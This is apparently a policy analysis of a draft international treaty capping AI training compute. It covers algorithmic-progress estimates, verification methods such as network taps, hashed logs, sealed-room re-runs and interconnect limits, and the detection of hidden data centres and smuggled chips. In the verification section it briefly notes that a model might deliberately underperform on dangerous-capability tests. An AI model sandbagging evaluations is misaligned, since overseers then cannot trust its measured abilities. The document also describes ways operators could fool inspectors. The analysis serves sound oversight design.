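Estimates of *a* vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) found a threefold annual improvement between 2012 and 2023, and the draft treaty uses that figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, also from a 2024 study. The threefold figure covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, and excludes the later tuning that has recently produced large gains.

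In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly the minimum compute needed for a given benchmark score had fallen. The median was 16-fold a year, and another way of averaging the results gave about 60-fold. A critic replied that some of the early models, such as Grok 3, had used compute inefficiently, which made their successors look unusually efficient. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another suspect model, the median stayed at 16-fold and the higher figure fell to 44-fold. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but agreed that threefold a year was too low for this kind of progress.

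Scher measured how little compute developers need to repeat what someone has already done. One method is distillation, in which they train a small model on the output of a larger one. If nobody has yet built a dangerous system, a developer under the cap has none to copy, so progress may be slower. The higher estimates are more relevant if a dangerous model already exists when the cap takes effect.

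Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is a tenfold gain a year. The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is about 2.5-fold, but half of its weight comes from the falling cost of running models rather than training them. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same.

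| Estimate | Annual gain | Range | Years until a 1,000-fold margin is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | not given | 15 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | 7.5 (3.4 to 16) |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.5–64× | 6.3 (1.7 to 17) |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 3.0 (1.8 to 10) |
| Scher, overall guess | 20× | 2–200× | 2.3 (1.3 to 10) |

The ranges are wide because companies rarely publish how much computing they used, and benchmarks go out of date quickly. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual pairs of models, the annual gain ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

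The gains also seem to depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained older types of model and found that a decade of progress might have brought only a 20-fold improvement at 10^16 FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for progress overall. Small runs may therefore benefit much less than the headline rates imply, which would help a cap work. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the proposed cap, and did not test gains from better data. A lasting cap might also lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small runs, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests.

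Progress could also speed up if AI systems do the research. In Tadepalli's simulations, this caused a self-sustaining acceleration without additional computing power in 49% of runs, though Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as a probability. The draft treaty would let data centres keep running existing models, so the risk of such an acceleration depends largely on how well those models can already do AI research.

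### Lowering the cap

The parties can restore the margin by lowering the cap. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower it immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China must both approve the change. If efficiency triples each year, the cap has to fall from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP within five years. As in the fishery, the burden falls on those who obey. The starting cap is already below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, and each reduction would exclude more harmless projects unless they got an exemption.

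Regular reductions may not be enough, because progress is uneven. The draft cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. At a threefold gain each year, that much progress would take almost two years.

A lower cap also does nothing about computers that nobody monitors. The draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of top speed, such a cluster performs about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. With threefold yearly progress, the illustrative danger threshold falls to that level in just under eight years, and with tenfold progress in under four. The drafters accept that the exemption would have to shrink as efficiency improved, and at threefold a year it would be smaller than a single H100 within three years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar also improves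 by 49% a year, so with threefold progress the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about 4.5-fold a year.

The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks governments would probably need a restriction like this to hold AI back for more than a few months, and considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Because nobody can make researchers forget a method, such progress is harder to undo than overfishing, where the stock can recover if boats leave it alone.

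The American standard for arms treaties also requires that others be able to respond to a violation in time, and a large margin in FLOP may give them very little time. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40% of top speed, it could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 19 days. A party that expelled the inspectors and started a forbidden run could finish before the others agreed on sanctions. The drafters acknowledge this weakness. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen a breakout to a decade or more, but the drafters chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

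### What would settle the question

For a fishery, the best test is a survey of the stock that doesn't rely on fishers' reports. If the stock stays well above its danger level for several years, the quota is absorbing the cheating, even if nobody knows exactly how much there is. A falling stock means the margin is too small or something else is harming the fish, and either is a reason to cut the catch.

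For a ceiling on weapons, analysts can estimate the largest stockpile a rival could hide and calculate whether it would change the outcome of a war. Governments will still disagree if they want their weapons for different purposes. For a ban, analysts need to compare the smallest useful stockpile with the smallest that inspectors would reliably find. If a useful stockpile could escape detection, a low ceiling may be safer than a ban.

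For computing, researchers could measure progress at the scale the cap allows by training models of fixed sizes between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP with each year's best methods and testing them for dangerous abilities. The draft treaty would produce some of this evidence, since inspectors would monitor runs in the same range. On Epoch AI's current estimate, a thousandfold margin could last ten years or less than two. The tests would narrow this estimate considerably, though they could miss a dangerous ability and can't predict another advance like the transformer.

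## Can a state prove what its data centres do without giving up secrets?

A limit on AI computing needs an equivalent of the covers that hid warhead designs from New START's inspectors. Data centres hold customers' data, code and sometimes military work. They also hold the *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and a rival who copied those would have the model. If inspectors could confirm what the chips were doing without seeing this information, honest states would have much less reason to refuse inspections.

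### Three checks at a declared site

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of RAND and four co-authors separate the search for hidden sites from the checks at a *declared site*, a facility that a state has reported to the other parties and opened to agreed checks. Suppose a state reports that such a site was used throughout March to answer customers' questions with one particular model. Inspectors have to establish whether that model produced the answers, whether it has the properties the rule requires, such as a passing score on a safety test, and whether the chips did anything else that month.

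Baker and co-authors describe six sources of evidence: security features built into the chips, taps on the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They think each could eventually verify compliance by itself, but that states should combine several. The three that rely on people need little new technology, but they work only if someone who knows the secret reveals it or lies unconvincingly. States will probably be able to evade the three technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems.

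### Counting chips and hours

The accounting resembles the stocktaking that nuclear inspectors do with plutonium. At a data centre, inspectors count the chips, note their types and work out how much computing the site could have done. Ten thousand H100s have 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the site's records cover 6.9 million, 300,000 are unaccounted for. At 40% of top speed, those hours would yield about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is under the draft superintelligence treaty's cap of 10^24, but the unaccounted hours from three such months would together exceed it.

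Some of the gap has innocent causes, since chips break down or wait for work. Inspectors can check the claimed idle time against the site's power use. At a workshop in May 2026, Baker outlined another idea, which is to test the chips' memory. If a chip has to store random data from the inspectors and return it on demand, it has less room for an undeclared model.

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, governments can verify the amount of computing and its division between training and inference, either now or soon. But a count is useful only if nobody adds or rewires chips afterwards. Seals on the cabinets help, though probably not enough against a government with years to practise opening them. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya therefore treats seals as a backup.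 The main protection would be cameras, sensors or guards that watch the building, the cabling and everyone who touches the equipment.

### Recording traffic without reading it

To find out what the chips were computing, inspectors need evidence from inside the site. Cankaya would collect it with *network taps*, devices that copy the data passing along a cable, for instance by splitting off some of the light in an optical fibre. The procedure goes roughly like this:

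1. The taps copy everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, such as a customer's question and the model's answer.
2. They compute a *hash* of each record and send only the hash to the inspectors. A hash is a short code derived from the data. Anyone who has the record can compute the code again, but in practice nobody can reconstruct a long record from its code or find a second record with the same one. The host keeps the records.
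3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The host has to bring the matching records to a sealed computer room on its own premises. If it has altered a record, the hash no longer matches.
4. A computer in the room gives the declared model the recorded question and compares the new answer with the recorded one.
5. Only a result in an agreed form leaves the room, such as "match" or "no match". The operators then wipe the computer's memory.

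The host commits to every record before it learns which ones the inspectors will choose, so it can't alter only those.

Neither side would trust a tap that contained the other's chips, so Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in the working paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a design that needs no processor trusted by both. Taps would sit on every wire that carries information between the AI chips and the outside world, and several simple processors from different suppliers would compute each hash and compare results. The host would also receive a copy of everything the taps send out, so it would notice if one of them was transmitting secrets.

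Examiners could also use a sealed room to test whether a model has the required properties. Speakers at the May workshop discussed tests in which the developer never hands over the model and the examiners never hand over their questions, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary from its co-host FAR.AI. However, a model might deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the open challenges, and more careful hashing will not solve it.

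### How many jobs to re-run

Re-running every job would double the site's computing bill, but a small sample goes a long way. If a share *f* of the logged jobs is false and inspectors re-run *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

so if 0.1% of the jobs are false, re-running 3,000 finds at least one with a chance of about 95%. The total number of jobs hardly matters. Three thousand is enough whether the site logged a million or a billion.

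| Share of logged jobs that is false | 300 re-run | 3,000 re-run | 30,000 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Whether 0.1% cheating is tolerable depends on the size of the site. At a site with 100,000 H100s, it is the work of 100 chips, which could perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, slightly more than the draft treaty allows for a whole training run. But if inspectors re-ran 3,000 jobs every day, an operator cheating at that rate would have a 5% chance of escaping detection on the first day and almost no chance of escaping it for a week.

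This arithmetic treats all jobs as the same size. A single training run could count as one job among millions, so inspectors should sample jobs in proportion to their computing time.

The sample can also reveal only false entries in the log, not missing ones. If the host leaves a job out, inspectors could re-run every logged job and find nothing wrong, just as Iraq's declared uranium passed its inspections. Inspectors therefore also need the count of chip-hours, which would include hours the host can't explain. If the host logs the job as something else to account for those hours, it risks a mismatch when inspectors re-run it.

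Honest sites can produce mismatches too. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and sometimes the answer. Suppose this happens in one honest job in a thousand. Re-running 3,000 jobs a day would then produce about three mismatches a day at an honest site and six at a site where another 0.1% of jobs were false. One day's results would be too few to distinguish the sites reliably, but over a month the totals would be about 90 and 180, which are easy to tell apart if the parties have agreed on the normal rate beforehand.

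Cankaya therefore wants long testing to learn what ordinary faults look like, and then agreed steps for investigating each anomaly until it is identified as an error or a violation. Otherwise a cheat can blame a malfunction, or the agreement can collapse over a real one. Roy Rinberg, now at Anthropic, presented a prototype at the May workshop that overcomes the problem of varying answers, at least for inference.

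### Proofs instead of re-runs

Cryptography may eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer. The proof is *zero-knowledge*, meaning it reveals nothing else about the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI as one possible use.

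The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. On a single H100, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that someone can check the proof of a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds. The proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model.

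That is far too much computing for every answer, but sampling helps here too. If the host had to prove a random 0.1% of its answers, it would need 7 to 9% more computing. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Re-running the same 0.1% takes only about 0.1% more computing, plus the cost of the sealed room.

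Anthropic's team doesn't guarantee that its paper, its formally checked protocol and the program people run match exactly. A proof about one answer also doesn't show what the chips did the rest of the time, so inspectors would still need to account for that time.

Modern chips can provide evidence more easily, by certifying which program they are running. This works for a company that trusts the chipmaker. It is much less convincing between rival governments, because one may have influence over the chipmaker and the other has physical access to the chips and could try to tamper with them.

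### Slower links between chips

A much simpler method is for inspectors to cap the speed of the links between machines, without looking at the content of the traffic. To train a large model, many machines each work on part of the data and repeatedly exchange their proposed corrections to the weights. When the model answers questions, each machine can work without the others. A site with capped links can therefore keep serving customers but can't efficiently train anything large.

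Training a model requires a machine to exchange far more data than inference does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, use DeepSeek-R1 as an example. It has 671 billion weights, so a set of corrections to them, at two bytes per weight, comes to 1.34 terabytes, and a machine might have to exchange that much about every ten seconds. A 72-chip machine that only answers questions needs about 1.4 megabytes a second. A link limited to 10 megabytes a second would leave inference unaffected, but a single exchange of corrections would take about 37 hours.

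Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by a MIRI researcher, tested the idea on two machines with two A100 chips each. Ordinary training of small language models sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines. Answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes a second on average, and generating images, the heaviest of the permitted tasks, peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second separated training from the permitted tasks.

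They also tried DiLoCo, a training method that reduces communication by having machines exchange corrections less often, in this case every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still reached 150 to 200 megabytes a second, so the monitor detected them. If each step took ten seconds, training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 on this schedule over a 10-megabyte-a-second link would take about 28 times as long.

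The result is encouraging for a method that engineers could install in a few weeks, but the test was very small. The monitor also ran on the host's own machines, so a dishonest host could easily have faked the readings. A real system would have to enforce the limit in separate hardware, which the engineering firm Amodo has begun to prototype. Better training methods could narrow the gap further. A cap on links between machines also doesn't stop a small training run inside a single machine.

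A more basic problem is that training is changing. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that went well. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether link limits would stop this kind of training.

### Inference only, or training too?

These methods work best for a rule that permits only inference, which has led to a dispute about what researchers should build first. Under such a rule, the parties would draw up a list of approved models. Inspectors would check each model as the host loaded it, slow the links between machines, and re-run a sample of the answers. Any training would be a violation, so nobody would have to judge whether a training run was too large or too dangerous.

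Inference also divides into small pieces, so an inspector can re-run thousands of answers with little compute, whereas training is one long calculation. To make training checkable, the host would save the weights at intervals and commit to each copy by hash. Inspectors would then start from one copy, use the same data and code, and check whether they reach the next. If ten of a run's 1,000 stretches between copies are false, re-running 30 stretches has only a 26% chance of including a false one and takes 3% of the compute used for the whole run. The sealed room would also have to be large enough to train the model. Baker and co-authors add that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

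Advocates of starting with inference therefore have a good practical case. *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing AI development, proposes verified inference first and verified training later. Starting with inference also gives a treaty a way to begin. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because nobody could check what they were doing. Verified inference would let operators turn them back on.

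Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the money and political effort into verifying that data centres run only inference. Verifying training is more demanding, but it would allow some training to continue, which would matter a lot to governments. A ban on all training at large sites would stop harmless models in medicine or weather forecasting along with dangerous ones, and a state that considered this too great a loss might not sign. The ban would also leave the parties with no way to restart training under supervision once they wanted to.

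AI could also keep advancing under an inference-only rule. Approved models can write code and help with research, so better algorithms could accumulate while training was banned. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a "software overhang" and fears a sudden burst of progress when training resumes. Starting with inference makes sense for an emergency pause, but a cap like the draft treaty's permits smaller training runs, so inspectors would have to verify training as well.

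### Publishing how companies divide their computing

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would begin with regular reporting by AI companies, a less ambitious step than a treaty. Companies would report how much of their computing goes to research that makes AI more capable, to safety research and to customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI, short of switching the chips off, depends on such audited reports. A company could otherwise use computing hidden from auditors to get round a delay on training or on using a new model internally.

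Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could report its use of computing. The company logs every job with its owner, chip type, chip-hours, model and data. It converts the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and AI tools and human reviewers decide which jobs count as "capabilities" work. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects outside that category, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of the computing classified as outside the category were really capabilities work, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including some of it, but if only 1% were, the chance would be 26%.

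In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that isn't holding back spends about two-thirds of its computing on capabilities research. A slowdown might reduce that share to 20% and leave half of the computing for customers. Classification is the hardest part, because much safety research also makes models more useful. Dean and Larsen count anything with both effects as capabilities work, and accept that many cases will be borderline.

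They consider the basic version too easy to cheat if a slowdown depended on it. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to around 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the limit. If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reported 20% might actually be using 26%, which would still be a large slowdown. But at a company with 100,000 H100s, 6% is equivalent to 6,000 chips, which in a year could reach about 75 times the draft treaty's cap. Audited disclosures are therefore precise enough for a rule that slows research, but much too imprecise for a ban on a single run.

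They also have an advantage that treaties lack, because a company's own government can punish it for lying. Dean and Larsen would put the figures in the safety framework that California requires of leading AI companies, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties. These penalties would not deter a government that was helping its companies cheat.

### What still leaks

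If the sealed room releases only "match" or "no match", very little information can escape. Three thousand answers a day amount to 375 bytes. A rival who secretly rigged the room to leak DeepSeek-R1's weights through its answers would need almost ten million years. Small secrets are harder to protect, because the same answers could carry about 20,000 words a year, enough to describe a new algorithm or list a military customer's requests. The host would see every answer, though, and an honest host would notice a suspicious number of mismatches.

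The sensors and link monitors are a bigger concern because their data may reveal more as analysis improves. Daley's *Proving the Negative* argues that better analysis gives inspectors more assurance but also leaks more secrets. Today, a record of a site's power use may show only whether the chips are training or answering questions. With better tools, the same record might reveal how large the model is or when the armed forces are using it, and a rival could store old records until it had those tools. Vaynman made a similar point about inspection drones.

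One response is to collect less information. A coarse sensor shows inspectors less detail, which the May workshop's summary counts as an advantage where rivals worry about secrets, but it also increases the margin of error. How much error to accept is a political judgement, as it was for the test-ban inspections, because engineers cannot determine whether missing 0.1% of a rival's computing is tolerable.

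Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, this reduces what a rival could gain in a conflict from having been let in. Saddam's inspectors had to search his palaces, but nobody needs to put a data centre in a palace. Hashes and sealed rooms don't hide where the building is, however, and after the bombing of Iran's declared nuclear sites some governments may regard a list of their data centres as a list of targets. (For the largest ones, satellites have probably given the location away already.)

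The AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead have states show each other nearly all their AI research, including code and designs, and discuss what to ban, according to *Total research transparency would be nice*. Inspectors could then understand what they were looking at, and researchers would find it harder to disguise a forbidden project. But a state that cheated could use its rivals' best ideas to do so. Governments that refused to let in a few seismologists in 1963 would need a very strong reason to agree to this.

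### How close the methods are

Nobody can yet install a complete system and rely on it against a hostile government. According to the summary of the May workshop, which more than 100 researchers attended, many of the approaches were not ready for use at scale, although higher-assurance systems were becoming technically feasible.

Harack and colleagues, led from Oxford University, judged in July 2025 that rules on data-centre computing could not yet be verified but could be after five years of serious effort. They assumed difficult conditions, including fast algorithmic progress and training spread across many small sites. Their design needs hardware built for verification in the data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust to run the confidential checks. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

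MIRI's Cankaya wants a system made from existing parts that governments could install in weeks or months. This is a design requirement, not yet a forecast. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists several unanswered engineering questions, including whether the light in a fibre stays strong enough after a tap splits it, and whether factories could make enough taps that can handle the traffic. An inference-only demonstration would come first.

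Amodo is the most optimistic, but it is a hardware firm that builds these systems and has a commercial interest in them. It is combining network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a tougher test on H100 servers, in which a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

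Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one or two years. The post's author has also recommended grants to groups working on it. The project also proposes audited disclosure, which could start sooner because it relies mostly on company records.

The gap between one year and five matters because better algorithms weaken any cap in the meantime.

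### A trial with two sets of attackers

The best test would be a larger version of Lucid's between rival governments. Amodo cites as a precedent the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. For AI, each government could provide a data centre with a few thousand chips, run ordinary work on it for several months, and let the other install the taps, sensors and sealed room.

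One team would work for the host and try to slip forbidden jobs past the inspectors. If the system caught all 29 of 29 attempts, the parties could be 95% confident that it catches at least nine in ten. The attempts would have to vary, because 29 versions of one trick would prove little. Weeks without attempts would show the rate of false alarms.

The other team would work for the inspectors and try to steal secrets planted by the host, such as the size of a dummy model or the timing of a fake military job. The team should keep the recordings and try again a year later with better software, which would test Daley's argument directly. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on how much cheating, leakage and cost they could accept, or each would interpret the results to suit itself.

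If forbidden jobs got past the system at a scale that mattered, states would have to fall back on counting chips and switching many of them off. If the planted secrets leaked, honest states would be right to keep refusing inspections. If the system passed both tests, a government would find it much harder to give an innocent reason for still keeping inspectors out.

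## Could a large computing project stay hidden?

Sealed rooms and network taps work only on chips that a state has declared. A government that wants to break a compute limit can leave some chips undeclared, just as Iraq did not declare its enrichment plants to nuclear inspectors. The other parties can look for the building that houses these chips, or count chips from the factory onward and ask where the missing ones went.

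### Looking for the building

An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server, network and cooling. A site with 10,000 of them needs about 14 megawatts, and one with 500,000 needs about 700, the output of a fair-sized power station. Newer chips need less power for the same work. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, which the site must remove. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment and the substation, and infrared sensors can detect the heat. Large sites also take many months to build, so analysts get more than one chance to notice them.

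Epoch AI already maps American data centres from satellite images, building permits and other local records, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes. But public searches miss most of the world's AI computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 large systems and estimated that they made up only 10 to 20% of existing capacity. This is an imperfect test of detection because the researchers had no spies, customs records or right to demand answers, but few of the owners were trying hard to hide.

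A determined state could put its chips inside a facility that already uses a lot of power. An aluminium smelter needs about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so one that makes half a million tonnes a year draws about 800 megawatts, enough for more than 500,000 H100s. If the government replaced the smelting equipment with chips, the power lines would look the same and the building would still be warm, though analysts might notice that no metal was leaving. A hydroelectric dam might work even better, because it has cold water and its power need never reach the public grid.

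Smaller sites attract less attention. A 100-megawatt site can hold about 70,000 H100s, and a country with many ordinary data centres of that size could hide a few more among them.

### Counting the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose watching for data centres but relying mainly on tracking chips. They think secret data centres may be hard to detect, and that better long-distance training methods will let many sites work as one. Chips are also closer to what an agreement is meant to limit, and only a few factories make them.

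The count works much like a nuclear inspector's stocktaking. Inspectors at the factory record how many working chips it makes and check that it destroys the faulty ones. They then follow the chips to the firms that build servers and to the data centres. The country has to account for any that are missing.

New chips would be easier to account for than the millions already sold, for which the parties would need declarations, sales records and visits to customers. The parties would also have to make sure that chips stayed where inspectors had found them, and could use cameras to do this at a large site.

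Another option is to check a chip's location remotely. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 km away. The check reveals only a rough location, which should make it easier for a state to accept. However, existing chips would need an extra processor, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the reply from somewhere else.

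The supply chain has other narrow points besides TSMC's factories. Nvidia designs most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that the factories need to print very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

China's own chip industry is the main gap. Huawei designs AI chips and the Chinese company SMIC makes them, so inspectors could not find them in Nvidia's or TSMC's records. But the US House Select Committee on the CCP judges that China still can't make frontier AI chips at the scale, quality or yield it needs. A secret Chinese project would therefore depend heavily on foreign chips, or on parts China had already stockpiled.

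That stockpile is large. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced *dies*, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, from TSMC. Huawei's 910C processor uses two dies, so that could be enough for about a million processors. Huawei also stockpiled a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory after news of planned export controls leaked. TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had made, but it couldn't tell from that count who was buying them.

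If China joined a treaty, inspectors could work in SMIC's factories too. A secret chip factory would be much harder to build than a secret data centre, because it needs hundreds of specialised machines and a steady supply of chemicals. So Chinese production mostly makes the count of chips made before the inspectors arrive less reliable.

### What smuggling shows

American export controls have tested chip tracking in practice, with poor results. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing and 3% of the world's.

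Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. The first adds up alleged cases of missing or diverted chips, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but the true share could be 10% or well over half. This method gives about 530,000.

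The second method starts with sales in China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise. It multiplies the number of dealers in 2024, probably between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could range from about 200 to 12,000. Adding the chips that buyers import without a dealer gives a total of about 700,000. The two methods' results agree, which is mildly reassuring, but ranges this wide were always likely to overlap.

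Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. One is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Stocktaking revealed the shortfall but couldn't show where the missing chips had gone.

The other case involves servers from the American company Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder, and Steven Chang, who had run its Taiwanese business, with conspiring to divert servers to China. On 8 December they added a third defendant, Shuwei Shao, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors say Shao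 used his own companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the other two are at large.

The new indictment also complicates the estimate. In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro case as separate, because Megaspeed seemed to buy from other suppliers. If some of the Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed, the two totals may partly overlap.

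The court records describe how the smugglers allegedly fooled inspectors. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that the inspectors saw dummy servers and that the real ones had already gone to China. At the usual eight chips each, the real servers would hold almost 17,000 chips. That December, Taiwanese broker Willy Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers just before a US government inspection. Sun agreed to plead guilty to four counts in November 2026.

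An inspector who accurately counts boxes and reads labels can still miss dummy servers. A better check would be to make each server sign a message or do a calculation, which a dummy can't do.

Other cases suggest the problem is widespread. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China. In October, American authorities arrested the owner of a Californian company over more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

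The United States has since tightened its export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It also restricts exports to overseas data centres that rent a lot of computing to companies from China and certain other countries. Both changes took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The second change addresses remote use, which counting chips cannot detect, because a rented chip can stay where the records place it while someone in another country trains a model on it. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out rented chips.

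A treaty could do better than export controls have. China has no duty to help enforce American law, and American inspectors can't search its data centres. If China accepted a limit, inspectors could follow a missing shipment to its buyer. But the smugglers in these cases seem to have been mostly private traders, and a government could hide chips much more carefully. The authorities also caught many of the smugglers only after the chips had gone, which helps with punishment but doesn't show where the chips are now.

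### How much might escape

A member of the MIRI team that drafted the superintelligence treaty guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows. Some would be chips that a state hid before the treaty began. Others might be gaming processors bought in bulk and modified, though large purchases would be easy to notice. The hidden stock should shrink as chips wear out, but there are no good estimates of how fast. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, about 40% would be gone after five years.

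The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* examines the question in more detail, using a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to control AI development together. It estimates how many chips China could collect without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating, assuming that China starts secretly diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments are competent.

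According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing could stay hidden, with 80% confidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75% of the roughly 200 million that exist worldwide by then in the scenario. Astral Codex Ten gives a slightly more pessimistic figure, saying that the parties could trace all but 1.5% of existing chips.

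These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. A government that began three years before the deal could presumably hide more, and the Super Micro case is a reason to doubt that enforcement would be competent. The estimates also leave out the chance of finding the project after the deal begins, which would reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and is still very uncertain.

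The table shows how much computing each stock could do in 90 days at 40% of top speed. It includes the smuggled chips for comparison, although they are not all in one place or under one owner.

| H100-equivalents | Basis | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | MIRI, low end | 3 × 10^25 | 2.9 days |
| 500,000 | MIRI, high end | 1.6 × 10^27 | 83 minutes |
| 660,000 | Smuggled to China by end of 2025 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 63 minutes |
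| 1,500,000 | AI Futures Project, median | 4.7 × 10^27 | 28 minutes |

Even the smallest stock, 10,000 chips, would pass the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in three days. No plausible search would find it in time, so a cap that low can bind only the chips that inspectors already monitor. The same 10,000 chips would take about ten months to reach a looser cap of 10^26 FLOP, but 500,000 chips would take only six days.

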